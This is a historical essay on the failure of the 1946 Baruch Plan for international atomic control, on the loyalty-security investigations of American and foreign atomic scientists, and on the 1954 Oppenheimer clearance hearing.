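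These difficulties would probably not have defeated the 1946 plan by themselves, because a secret bomb programme then needed very large plants. But to find such plants, the Authority's staff would have had to search the Soviet Union on foot and from the air.

### Why openness could be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states often turn down agreements that would save both sides the cost of an arms race because inspectors would learn things useful in a war, as well as whether a state was cheating. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a state could always let in enough inspectors to prove that it was not cheating.

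In their model, one state might build a new weapon while another watches. A deal has to stop the first state from cheating in secret, which requires

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. It is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in one period (λ) times the gain from having the weapon (G), minus the cost of trying (k). The left-hand side is what a cheating state stands to lose. S is the value the deal creates, and the bracket is the chance that the other state finds out, either because the weapon appears or because monitoring catches the attempt (probability τ). The factor δ, a little below one, makes future gains count slightly less than present ones.

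Suppose δ is close to one, λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 10 and G is 50. The temptation is then 4, and monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts. If the weapon is twice as valuable, the temptation rises to 9 and monitoring has to catch almost nine in ten.

The deal also has to be safe for the state that lets inspectors in. As τ rises, the watching state learns more about the other's factories, forces and weaknesses. At some point, using this knowledge to attack or to build more weapons would serve it better than keeping the agreement. If that point came when monitoring caught half of all attempts, the two states could make a deal in the first example but not in the second. If inspectors could learn only whether the state was cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however valuable the weapon.

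In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security, although Iraq had no forbidden weapons left by the end of the decade. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. But he had another reason to keep inspectors out, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

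Careful design can reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed inspecting only one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987.

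### The Soviet Union in 1946

By this reasoning, the Soviet Union was close to the worst case. The Americans knew very little about its atomic programme, and its first bomb would change the balance of power far more than its hundredth would, so they needed very thorough inspection. But the Soviet government had more to lose from inspection than an open society would, because it kept so much secret, including the locations of potential targets for American bombers.

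The plan did make agreement easier in one way, by concentrating on fissile material, whose production Coe and Vaynman consider simpler to inspect than the making of bombs. But the Soviet Union was one of the hardest countries to inspect.

Soviet officials had some reason to fear an attack. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among the Americans who favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Even Bertrand Russell, who later wrote the Russell-Einstein manifesto against nuclear war, called on the United States to threaten war. Most Americans did not want another war, and Truman's government did not start one, but in 1946 nobody in Moscow could be sure that it wouldn't.

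A neutral inspectorate could avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. The Atomic Development Authority might have been such a body, but Skobel'tsyn, the Soviet delegation's scientific adviser, wrote that year that any control organisation would be "in reality, probably… American".

The model fits 1946 well, but Coe and Vaynman's early Cold War evidence comes from later. A 1951 CIA report said that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but also expose more American secrets. A 1959 Soviet proposal raised a similar worry. Neither proves that Stalin refused inspection in 1946 for this reason, since he might have refused simply because he wanted a bomb.

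### What Stalin and Molotov wanted

In an essay for the Wilson Center, the historian David Holloway describes the cables that Stalin and Molotov exchanged about the UN talks in late 1946. Both men took the talks seriously. Molotov sent Stalin draft resolutions, and Stalin told him which wording to insist on. When Molotov suggested adding inspection to the Soviet proposals, Stalin's only comment was that atomic inspection would be permanent and so should be separate from other arms inspection.

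This might suggest that Stalin was preparing for a real treaty. On 28 October he had also told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". But the next day Molotov told the General Assembly that the American plan was a device for keeping a monopoly. He warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

Holloway argues that Stalin and Molotov wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly. To do that, they had to attack the American plan and offer a sensible alternative, whether or not they thought agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. A directive drafted for Soviet diplomats in November 1948, summarised in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for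 International Control of Atomic Energy*, shows that the Soviet position had changed little. The diplomats were to say that quotas for atomic production were no use without a ban on the weapons.

Forty years later, Andrei Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Gromyko knew the Soviet position as well as anyone, but he was recalling another man's intentions. The Soviet crash programme to build a bomb is better evidence that Stalin would have kept it. Even so, a government can build a weapon and still be willing to trade it away, and the cables do not record Stalin discussing what he would have accepted in exchange.

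### Several causes, each sufficient

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and would probably have happened even without some of them. No order for the plan's stages suited both sides, and any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have frightened the Soviets. Many American officials wanted to keep their bombs, while Stalin wanted his own and opposed foreign missions in his country. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer, better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan.

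This is persuasive for the summer of 1946 but less certain for earlier years, because the causes were connected, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. American officials were reluctant to give up the bomb partly because they feared Stalin, and Stalin wanted a bomb partly because the Americans had one. Breaking this cycle early enough might have reduced several of the obstacles at once. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American.

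The case for a missed chance therefore depends mainly on 1945. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko believe that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. The historian Vladislav Zubok suggests that Truman's cancellation of lend-lease, the American wartime aid programme, may have hardened Soviet attitudes. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to create the UNAEC, but he gave up nothing by agreeing to talk, and friendly signals from Moscow could be misleading. Molotov sounded so conciliatory when he reached New York in October 1946 that American officials expected him to go easy on their plan.

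### Would anything have changed the outcome?

Niels Bohr proposed approaching Stalin about the bomb before it was used, and nobody tried it. If Roosevelt or Truman had done so, Stalin would at least have had less reason to see the bomb as a threat. But Soviet spies had already told him about it, and his own scientists had resumed work by 1943. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks Truman weakened his bargaining position in late 1945 by committing himself to international control before getting anything in return, so an earlier offer could have had the same drawback. Bohr's approach looks more promising if Stalin ordered the crash programme in reaction to Hiroshima and American secrecy than if he had already decided that a great power must have the bomb. Records of his reasons would help to settle this.

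A negotiator other than Baruch could have dropped the dispute over the veto, but not the foreign managers and surveyors on whom the consultants' original plan depended. Truman also chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, so a negotiator whom Soviet officials liked better might have lost the Senate's support. The State Department published the original plan in March 1946, almost three months before Baruch's speech. Soviet assessments from that spring would be especially useful, because if officials in Moscow had already rejected the plan, Baruch made little difference.

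The Americans could have changed the plan's stages by offering to stop making bombs on the day the treaty came into force, or to place their bombs under international guard while geologists surveyed Soviet uranium. Either offer would have answered *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which asked why the plan let the United States go on making bombs for most of the transition. This was the easiest change because it required no new president or Soviet leader, but it would not have made inspection safer for the Soviet Union. Gromyko's private instructions might show whether he had permission to accept foreign inspectors in return for an early end to American production. If he did, the Americans missed an opportunity by never making the offer.

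**Different leaders.** Roosevelt would probably have acted differently from Truman, but there is little reason to think he would have done better, since he had rejected Bohr's idea in 1944. A change of leader in Moscow might have mattered more. Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. They would still have inherited the bomb programme and the fear of American bombers. Zubok's suggestion would be stronger if private papers showed that Molotov or other senior officials doubted in 1945 that the Soviet Union needed a bomb.

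## What happened to scientists who campaigned

American scientists who campaigned for international control came under suspicion before Baruch had presented his plan. In February 1946 the public learned that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents that led investigators to Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on atomic energy in Montreal. May had given a Soviet officer reports and small samples of uranium. He pleaded guilty in London and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

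Congress was then deciding who should run atomic energy in the United States. Many scientists wanted a civilian commission, and their opponents used the spy scare against them. That June the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), which looked for communist influence in American life, investigated politically active scientists at Oak Ridge. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), an undergraduate thesis on the scientists' movement, describes how Representative J. Parnell Thomas presented the findings to his colleagues. He criticized the scientists for corresponding with people abroad and for being "very active in support of international civilian control" of atomic materials. Baruch had proposed international control to the United Nations that same summer on the president's behalf. Despite this opposition to the scientists, Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy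 Commission.

### The atomic spies

Some scientists really were spies, and in 1946 security officials had not yet found the most important of them. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. He passed several British security checks after the war and held a senior post at Harwell, Britain's atomic laboratory, until he confessed in January 1950. Theodore Hall, an American who joined Los Alamos at 18, had also given the Soviets information about the bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but its evidence came from decoded Soviet cables that the government did not want to produce in court. Prosecutors never charged him, and the public did not learn of his spying until the 1990s.

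An official reading an applicant's file in 1948 could not know how many other spies there were. One spy could do great harm, and refusing someone secret work harms them much less than sending them to prison, so it was reasonable to act on less evidence than a jury would need and to ask about communist ties. Fuchs had belonged to the German communist party and Nunn May to the British one. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *HUAC and the Manhattan Project* (2016) recounts that the FBI allegedly recorded Joseph Weinberg, a young physicist at Berkeley, giving a party official details of secret weapons research during the war. The FBI had made the recording illegally, so prosecutors could not use it, and Weinberg was later acquitted of perjury.

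Campaigning was not a useful warning sign of espionage. The scientists who gave speeches about international control made their views public, whereas Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, caused no trouble at Los Alamos and kept his politics to himself.

Officials and journalists also exaggerated what a spy could steal. In *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War*, the historian David Kaiser (2007) traces how, from 1948, newspapers came to describe "the atomic secret" as a formula or a blueprint. Before that, they had mostly used the phrase to mean factories and industrial skill. Suspicion therefore fell on theoretical physicists, who wrote formulas. Kaiser accepts that espionage helped the first Soviet bomb, as one of its chief designers, Yuli Khariton, admitted in the 1990s. But he notes that most claims about how much it helped come from former KGB agents, and that documents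 could not supply the factories or the practical skill.

### Loyalty orders and clearances

In March 1947, President Truman ordered a loyalty check on all civilian federal employees. According to *Loyalty-Security Programs*, he hoped to prevent harsher action by Congress. The order covered even employees who never saw classified information, and it required investigators to consult HUAC's files, among other sources.

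In *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*, Wulf (1976), who was an AEC security officer, traces changes in what the government had to show. At first an agency needed "reasonable grounds" to believe someone was disloyal. From 1951 a reasonable doubt about their loyalty was enough. Under President Eisenhower's order of April 1953, agencies could employ people only if employing them was "clearly consistent" with national security. Each change made it harder for employees to clear themselves. Eisenhower's order also dealt with disloyalty in the same programme as drunkenness, mental illness and "sexual perversion", and an amendment that October counted employees' refusal to incriminate themselves before a congressional committee against them. In 1956 the Supreme Court limited the programme to sensitive jobs.

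A scientist who wanted to do secret atomic work also needed an AEC clearance. The procedure changed over the years, but it usually went like this:

1. The FBI investigated the applicant's "character, associations, and loyalty", the legal test that the Atomic Energy Commission later quoted in its decision on J. Robert Oppenheimer.
2. The FBI reported what people had said, and AEC officials decided whether giving the applicant access would endanger the country.
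3. If they had doubts, they could withhold or suspend the clearance and send the applicant a list of charges.
4. The applicant could answer the charges at a hearing, with a lawyer, before a board that advised the AEC.

The main weakness was that applicants often could not find out who had accused them, and so could not question them. Wulf records that after a 1959 Supreme Court decision, the AEC became the first agency to grant applicants the right to question their accusers, with a few exceptions.

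Hearings could also cover matters outside the charges. In 1948 the physicist Robert Vought had to answer questions about a seminar series he had taken part in three years earlier, in which physicists in Philadelphia pieced together what they could about the bomb from open sources. The seminar was not among the charges, but it took up a significant part of the hearing. *A State of Rumor* (Wang, 2016) quotes the letter in which Vought finally learned that his employment "would not have endangered the common defense and security", but by then he had taken a job elsewhere.

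Scientists who did no secret work could also lose government positions because of unnamed informants. John P. Peters, a professor of medicine at Yale, met other scientists a few times a year to advise the Public Health Service on research grants. A loyalty board cleared him after he denied under oath that he was a communist. A higher board reopened the case, again without telling him who his accusers were, and he lost the position in 1953. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Program Under Attack* (1955) pointed out that he had never had access to confidential information. The Supreme Court ruled for him in June 1955, on the narrow ground that the higher board had no authority to reopen the case.

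### HUAC, the FBI and passports

HUAC could summon witnesses, publish accusations and ask the House to cite people for contempt if they refused to answer, but it could not convict anyone of disloyalty. Employers often punished the people it accused. David Bohm and Giovanni Rossi Lomanitz, two of Oppenheimer's former students, refused to answer the committee's questions in 1949. Both won the contempt cases brought against them, but Princeton had let Bohm go, and he left for Brazil to find work. Lomanitz lost his post at Fisk University and became a day labourer, living with his wife near Oklahoma City in a one-room shack made from aircraft-engine crates.

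The FBI collected information on people and groups whether or not anyone had accused them of a crime. It had a thick file on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which Manhattan Project veterans had founded to campaign on atomic energy. According to the federation's *The Early FAS and the FBI*, informants reported on public meetings, and the Navy sent one of its own scientists, rather against his will, to join the San Francisco chapter. The FBI found no evidence that communists controlled the group. Even so, Atomic Energy Commission member Willard Libby later asked whether the attorney general had ever considered listing it as subversive, because its newsletter seemed to oppose the government on several atomic questions.

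The State Department could keep Americans at home by refusing them passports and keep foreign scientists out by refusing them visas. This mattered a good deal because scientists depend on conferences and visits. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the department had no authority to refuse a passport because of a citizen's beliefs or associations.

### How many scientists

Nobody has a reliable count of the scientists who lost work. The best official figures cover the whole federal workforce under Truman's order. Wulf reports that officials referred 26,236 people to loyalty boards between 1947 and 1953. The government dismissed or refused to hire 560 of them, about 2 per cent. Another 6,828 withdrew their job applications before a decision. Some may have wanted to avoid a hearing and others may have found a different job, so the programme could have kept out anywhere from 560 to more than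 7,000 people.

The figures became less useful under Eisenhower. The government announced 8,008 "security risk" separations between May 1953 and September 1954. Senator Mike Monroney objected that the total did not show how many people had lost their jobs for subversion, only how many had accusations of it in their files. A Senate committee later found that disloyalty accounted for only a small percentage of the supposed risks.

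Figures for scientists are only partial. By 1950 about one in ten American scientists and engineers had to satisfy loyalty requirements to keep a clearance, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. That figure counts everyone subject to the requirements, whether or not they were harmed. Kaiser counts more than a dozen cases involving theoretical physicists between 1948 and 1954, all connected to Oppenheimer. Neither figure includes people who lost a university post because of gossip, or whom no university would hire. When the Army suspended staff at its Fort Monmouth laboratories in New Jersey in 1953, scientists there worried that a disproportionate number of those suspended were Jewish.

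### Five campaigners

The table compares five scientists who campaigned on atomic weapons. Officials did not always make a formal charge, so the third column sometimes gives the reason they recorded in private.

| Scientist | What he advocated | Charge or recorded reason | Sanction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Condon | Civilian and international control; scientific exchange with the Soviet Union | Suspicious associations | Years of HUAC attacks; clearance revoked in 1954 | Left government, then industry; returned to university work |
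| Linus Pauling | An end to nuclear tests; disarmament | Suspected communist sympathies | Passport refusals; loss of federal research money; Senate questioning | Kept campaigning and won the Nobel Peace Prize |
| Leo Szilard | International control; no atomic attack on Japan without warning | Unreliability, in General Groves's view | Army surveillance; exclusion from atomic work after the war | Moved into biology and kept campaigning |
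| Albert Einstein | International control; world government; no hydrogen bomb | "Radical background" | No wartime clearance for atomic work; FBI investigation | Never charged; kept his post |
| Frank Oppenheimer | International control | Former Communist Party membership, which he had denied | Loss of his university post | Ranched for a decade, then returned to teaching |

Condon's case was the most public. He was a distinguished theorist who had spent six weeks as Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos and resigned after clashing with Groves, partly over secrecy. After the war he ran the National Bureau of Standards and helped draft the law that created the AEC. Thomas, who had fought that law, became HUAC's chairman in 1947. On 1 March 1948 he issued a report calling Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The historian Jessica Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War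 Politics of Loyalty*, finds no accusation of any specific improper act in the report. HUAC objected mainly to the people Condon knew and to his membership in the American-Soviet Science Society, which exchanged openly published research.

The most damaging passage came from a letter by FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. HUAC quoted his statement that Condon had been in contact with an alleged spy but left out the next sentence, in which Hoover said there was no evidence linking those contacts to espionage. The Commerce Department, Condon's employer, had already cleared him, and the AEC cleared him in July. About 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in his honour. Truman refused to give Congress Condon's loyalty file and publicly defended him that September.

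Condon seemed to have won, but HUAC revived the charges in 1951, and that summer he left for a better-paid job at Corning Glass Works. The committee questioned him for six hours in 1952 and found nothing. In 1954 he received another clearance for a Navy project. The Navy withdrew the clearance in October, two days after the *Washington Post* reported it, and Vice President Richard Nixon, who was campaigning for that autumn's elections, took the credit. Condon had by then been cleared four times. He gave up in December, unwilling to continue "a potentially indefinite series of reviews and re-reviews". New York University offered to make him head of a department, then withdrew the offer amid rumours that it might lose federal money. In 1956 Washington University in St Louis gave him a permanent post. Arthur Compton, its chancellor until 1953, had hired other academics who had faced similar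 accusations.

Pauling was a chemist and needed little access to secrets, so the government mostly punished him financially and by restricting his travel. In 1952 the State Department refused him a passport for a scientific meeting in London. It let him go to Europe that summer after an outcry, refused him again later, and relented when he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954. He visited England in the summer of 1952 but did not go to the London laboratory that had the best X-ray photographs of DNA. Some accounts still blame the first refusal for his failure to discover DNA's structure before others did, since he might have seen the photographs if he had attended the meeting. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped collect signatures for his petition against nuclear tests. He refused to give them, and the senators did not pursue him for contempt.

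Officials began watching Szilard and Einstein before either man campaigned for international control. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking that Szilard, still a Hungarian citizen, be interned for the rest of the war, but the secretary of war refused. Groves disliked Szilard's constant arguments with management and his disregard for the rules on who could talk to whom. After the war Groves kept him out of the atomic laboratories. Army intelligence had turned Einstein down for secret work in 1940 because of his politics, though the Navy later employed him as a consultant on explosives. The day after Einstein spoke against the hydrogen bomb on television in February 1950, Hoover asked for a report on him. Immigration officials considered whether they could take away his citizenship but never tried, probably in part because he was the most famous scientist in the world.

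Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother, was also a physicist on the Manhattan Project. He had belonged to the Communist Party from 1937 to 1941 and denied it when a newspaper reported it in 1947. Two years later he admitted it to the House Un-American Activities Committee. The University of Minnesota ended his employment within an hour of the hearing. He could not get another university post for ten years, and he and his wife raised cattle in Colorado. Later he founded the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco.

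### Advocacy and association

Frank Oppenheimer lost his university job because he had been a member of the Communist Party and had lied about it. The university had a fair complaint about the lie. But he was teaching ordinary physics, and nobody had shown that he passed on a secret, so his past membership was a poor reason to keep him out of every university in the country for a decade.

John Mauchly, a designer of the early computer ENIAC, is a much clearer case of punishment for advocacy. Drueding reports that Mauchly lost his clearance in January 1950 because someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy. Congress had made civilian control the law more than three years earlier.

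Most campaigners' cases fell between these two, because campaigning involved associating with other people. A scientist who wanted cooperation with the Soviet Union signed letters, met foreigners and joined societies that had some communist members. Investigators could then list the societies and the people without objecting to the scientist's opinion. Condon's file follows this pattern. Thomas, who was unusually frank about his motives, wrote in 1946 that scientists had a weakness for "attending meetings, signing petitions, sponsoring committees".

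### Qian Xuesen

The case of Qian Xuesen, who was not a campaigner, shows what a government could lose by excluding a scientist. Qian was a Chinese-born rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology who had advised the American military during the war. In June 1950 the Army revoked his clearance because the FBI believed he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s. Qian denied it. He had attended social gatherings with party members, but the evidence that he had joined was weak.

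Qian Xuesen decided to go back to China. The US government detained him for two weeks and ordered his deportation, but forbade him to leave for five years because he knew too much about rockets. In 1955 the United States let him go during negotiations over Americans held in China, and within about a year he was running the Chinese missile programme. In 1966 China launched a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead and exploded it over its own test site.

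Qian gave China's missile programme an experienced leader whom it would have struggled to find elsewhere. Dan Kimball, who had been under secretary of the Navy, called the American treatment of him "the stupidest thing this country ever did", though its effect is easy to overstate. China wanted missiles with or without Qian, the Soviet Union supplied rockets for Chinese engineers to copy, and he might have gone home eventually anyway. If the Army's aim was to protect American knowledge of rockets, it would have done better to keep him at work in California.

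### France and the Soviet Union

In April 1950 the French prime minister, Georges Bidault, dismissed Frédéric Joliot-Curie as head of the country's atomic energy commission. The government had known for years that Joliot-Curie was a communist. It had put him in charge of the new commission after the war, when the Communist Party sat in the cabinet. By 1950 the party was in opposition and Joliot-Curie led an international peace movement close to Moscow. That March he launched the Stockholm Appeal, a petition for an absolute ban on atomic weapons under strict international control. Bidault dismissed him after he told a party congress in April that progressive scientists would never give their knowledge to a war against the Soviet Union.

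Bidault openly gave a political reason for dismissing Joliot-Curie, without using a board or secret informants. He had a better reason than Thomas had against Condon, because Joliot-Curie headed a state atomic programme and had announced in advance which war he would not help with. Joliot-Curie kept his professorship and continued campaigning until his death in 1958.

Andrei Sakharov helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and argued against nuclear tests from inside the programme. Khrushchev rebuked him in 1961 for opposing new tests, but he kept his job. In 1968 he wrote a long essay calling for cooperation with the United States, limits on missile defences and freedom of thought. After it circulated in typescript and appeared in the Western press, the authorities removed him from secret work. He returned to ordinary physics in Moscow and spent more and more time defending political prisoners.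 The government did not let him collect his Nobel Peace Prize in 1975.

In January 1980, after Andrei Sakharov condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the police put him on a plane to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, without charge or trial. He lived there under guard for almost seven years, and hospital staff force-fed him when he went on hunger strike. In December 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev telephoned to tell him he could return to Moscow.

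Condon could answer HUAC in the newspapers and had a president's support, while Sakharov had no court or free press to turn to. But the first step was much the same in all three countries. The government tolerated a scientist's views while he expressed them privately or while they suited its policy, and took away his access when he publicly opposed that policy.

### Those never charged

The sanctions may have had their largest effect on scientists whom nobody accused. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of Wang's 1999 book on the period, sets out her argument. Scientists had influence in 1945 and 1946 because they organised public support. As the investigations spread, they stopped doing so and tried to bargain privately with officials, usually for small changes to the clearance rules. Most of those accused defended their own loyalty and did not challenge the system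 used to judge it.

Some of this caution began as early as July 1946, when, after the attacks over Oak Ridge, the Federation's chairman, William Higinbotham, started checking its members for signs of the communist line. Later that month the executive committee of an affiliated education group dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, saying it wanted someone better known, and 13 of his 14 staff resigned. Drueding, drawing on Wang's research in FBI records, concludes that the committee doubted Melcher's loyalty. By May 1948 members of another affiliated group were proposing that the group separate scientific facts from opinions in its public statements and disown the opinions.

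Fear also set scientists against one another. In June 1949 J. Robert Oppenheimer told HUAC in a closed session that his former student Bernard Peters had been a communist in Germany. The testimony leaked to a newspaper in Rochester, where Peters taught. Condon wrote to Oppenheimer that he seemed to think he could "buy immunity" by becoming an informer. Oppenheimer partly retracted his testimony, and the University of Rochester kept Peters on. But the State Department made it hard for Peters to travel for his cosmic-ray research, and in 1951 he moved to India (American Institute of Physics, *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters*, 2025).

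Fear was probably only part of the reason the movement shrank. The Federation was $10,000 in debt by September 1946, six months before Truman's loyalty order. Einstein's fundraising committee stopped asking for money in June 1948, a month after the UNAEC reported deadlock, because its members no longer agreed on what to campaign for. Some wanted world government, some wanted to keep supporting the United Nations, and Harold Urey was considering an alliance of countries against the Soviet Union. The historian Alice Kimball Smith thought that many scientists went back to their laboratories and that others found they could do more as government advisers. Military research money gave scientists another reason to keep quiet.

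These explanations are hard to separate, because scientists who decided not to sign petitions seldom wrote down why. The timing suggests that the failure at the United Nations and the lack of money would have weakened the campaign even without the investigations. The investigations better explain why so few scientists with security clearances revived it in the early 1950s, when the hydrogen bomb gave them an obvious reason to.

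Some scientists spoke out. At a meeting in Berkeley in December 1954, the board and council of the American Association for the Advancement of Science protested against applying security tests to scientists who did no secret work. Condon, the association's retiring president, did not mention the subject in his address at the meeting. He had given up his fight for a clearance that month.

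## Was Oppenheimer excluded for his advice or as a security risk?

J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance six months before Condon stopped fighting for his. Oppenheimer had much more influence to lose. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers who advised the AEC, and he then stayed on as a consultant. He had a left-wing past and had lied to wartime security officers, and he had also given advice that the Air Force and advocates of the hydrogen bomb detested. It is hard to tell which of these led officials to take away his clearance, partly because they gave different reasons at each stage.

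### The hydrogen bomb report of 1949

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make heavy hydrogen fuse, which can release hundreds of times as much energy. In October 1949, soon after news of the Soviet atomic test, the AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss proposed a project to build one, with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence were soon lobbying for it too. The commission asked Oppenheimer's committee for advice.

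Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none would support a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) pointed out that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that even the theory was very uncertain. It still put the chance of success within five years at better than even. Its members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they urged the AEC to look into making more fissile material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

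The advisers disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others wanted it to give up the hydrogen bomb unconditionally, because a bomb with no upper limit on its power "might become a weapon of genocide". They thought American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also called the weapon evil, but they proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge might work even without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test.

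McGeorge Bundy, who later worked with Oppenheimer on disarmament and became his friend, criticised the majority in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found no solid reason for their hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example. He preferred Fermi and Rabi's idea, which he saw as an early version of a test ban, but nobody put it to Truman. Truman's final meeting on the subject, in January 1950, lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers nodded, he said the United States had no choice.

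### The disarmament panel of 1952

In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed a panel of five consultants on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman. Its members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). The panel soon agreed that the United States should postpone its first hydrogen bomb test, planned for 1 November.

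They argued that a successful test would prove to Soviet scientists that a hydrogen bomb was possible and push them to hurry. They also argued that if both countries agreed not to test, each could detect cheating without inspectors, and that the American lead in atomic bombs was large enough to make waiting safe. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning, replied that the Soviet Union would use the pause to catch up and then break the agreement. He also thought that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviet Union into disarming. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953.

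The consultants knew their idea was unwelcome. In September, according to a memo published by the Truman Library (1952), Dulles told Acheson that Oppenheimer and a colleague wanted to discuss whether the panel should report at all, because they feared a leak. The panel did submit a report, but Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, dismissed it in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. The test went ahead on schedule and destroyed a Pacific island.

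The panel's final report, in January 1953, warned that the Soviet Union would soon have enough bombs to devastate the United States, no matter how many more the Americans built. It urged the government to tell the public this and to pay more attention to air defence. President Eisenhower liked the call for candour, and Oppenheimer published a version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs* that July. The Air Force had come to distrust Oppenheimer because air defence and battlefield weapons competed with its long-range bombers for money and fissile material.

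### From suspension to the final vote

On 7 November 1953 William Borden, former staff director of Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Most of his evidence was old, and it included Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb. Eisenhower ordered officials to put a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and the country's atomic secrets. On 21 December Strauss, now the AEC's chairman, told Oppenheimer that the commission had suspended his clearance, and raised the possibility of resignation. Oppenheimer had a day to decide, and asked for a hearing.

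The Atomic Energy Commission's *Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer* (1953), signed by its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, followed two days later. Of its 24 allegations, 23 concerned Oppenheimer's communist and left-wing connections, including a false story he had told about a Soviet attempt to get atomic secrets. The last accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral and political grounds and of claiming that it was not feasible, although the letter also quoted his committee's estimate of a better than even chance of success. Nichols later wrote that he had been unhappy about including the hydrogen bomb. In *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (1954), Oppenheimer answered that he could not accept "the suggestion that I am unfit for public service".

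The hearing opened in Washington on 12 April 1954 and lasted until 6 May. Gordon Gray, a university president, chaired a board whose other two members were Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist. Roger Robb, an experienced prosecutor, presented the AEC's case. He had read secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, could not see, and the board had gone through the FBI file with Robb before the hearing began. The board refused Garrison's request to review the file with them too. Garrison and his colleagues had to leave the room at least three times while the board discussed secrets.

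Garrison was partly responsible for not having a clearance. He asked for one in January, changed his mind, and asked again in March, according to *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*, the historian Gregg Herken's source notes for *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. But Strauss then told Nichols not to give him an emergency clearance or delay the hearing for him.

Conant, Bush, Fermi, Rabi and Hans Bethe all testified for Oppenheimer. Teller testified against him on 28 April, after Robb had shown him a file of unfavourable material. Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but he had often disagreed with him and found his actions confusing. He wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more" (Atomic Archive, *The Oppenheimer Affair*). When Gray asked about the clearance, Teller said that if the question was one of wisdom and judgment since 1945, it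 would be wiser to refuse it. He was therefore objecting to Oppenheimer's advice rather than his loyalty.

Over the next two months the board, the general manager and the commission each gave a different account of what was wrong with Oppenheimer.

| Date in 1954 | Who | Main findings | Treatment of his hydrogen bomb advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | The board, by two votes to one | He was loyal and good at keeping secrets, but disregarded security rules, was open to influence and was not always candid | A fourth reason for refusal, because his attitude raised doubts about his future role |
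| 12 June | Nichols | He had been a communist in all but formal membership, and had lied | No sinister motive; relevant only to his truthfulness |
| 29 June | The AEC, by four votes to one | He had defects of character and had kept bad company | The majority said he had been entitled to his opinion |

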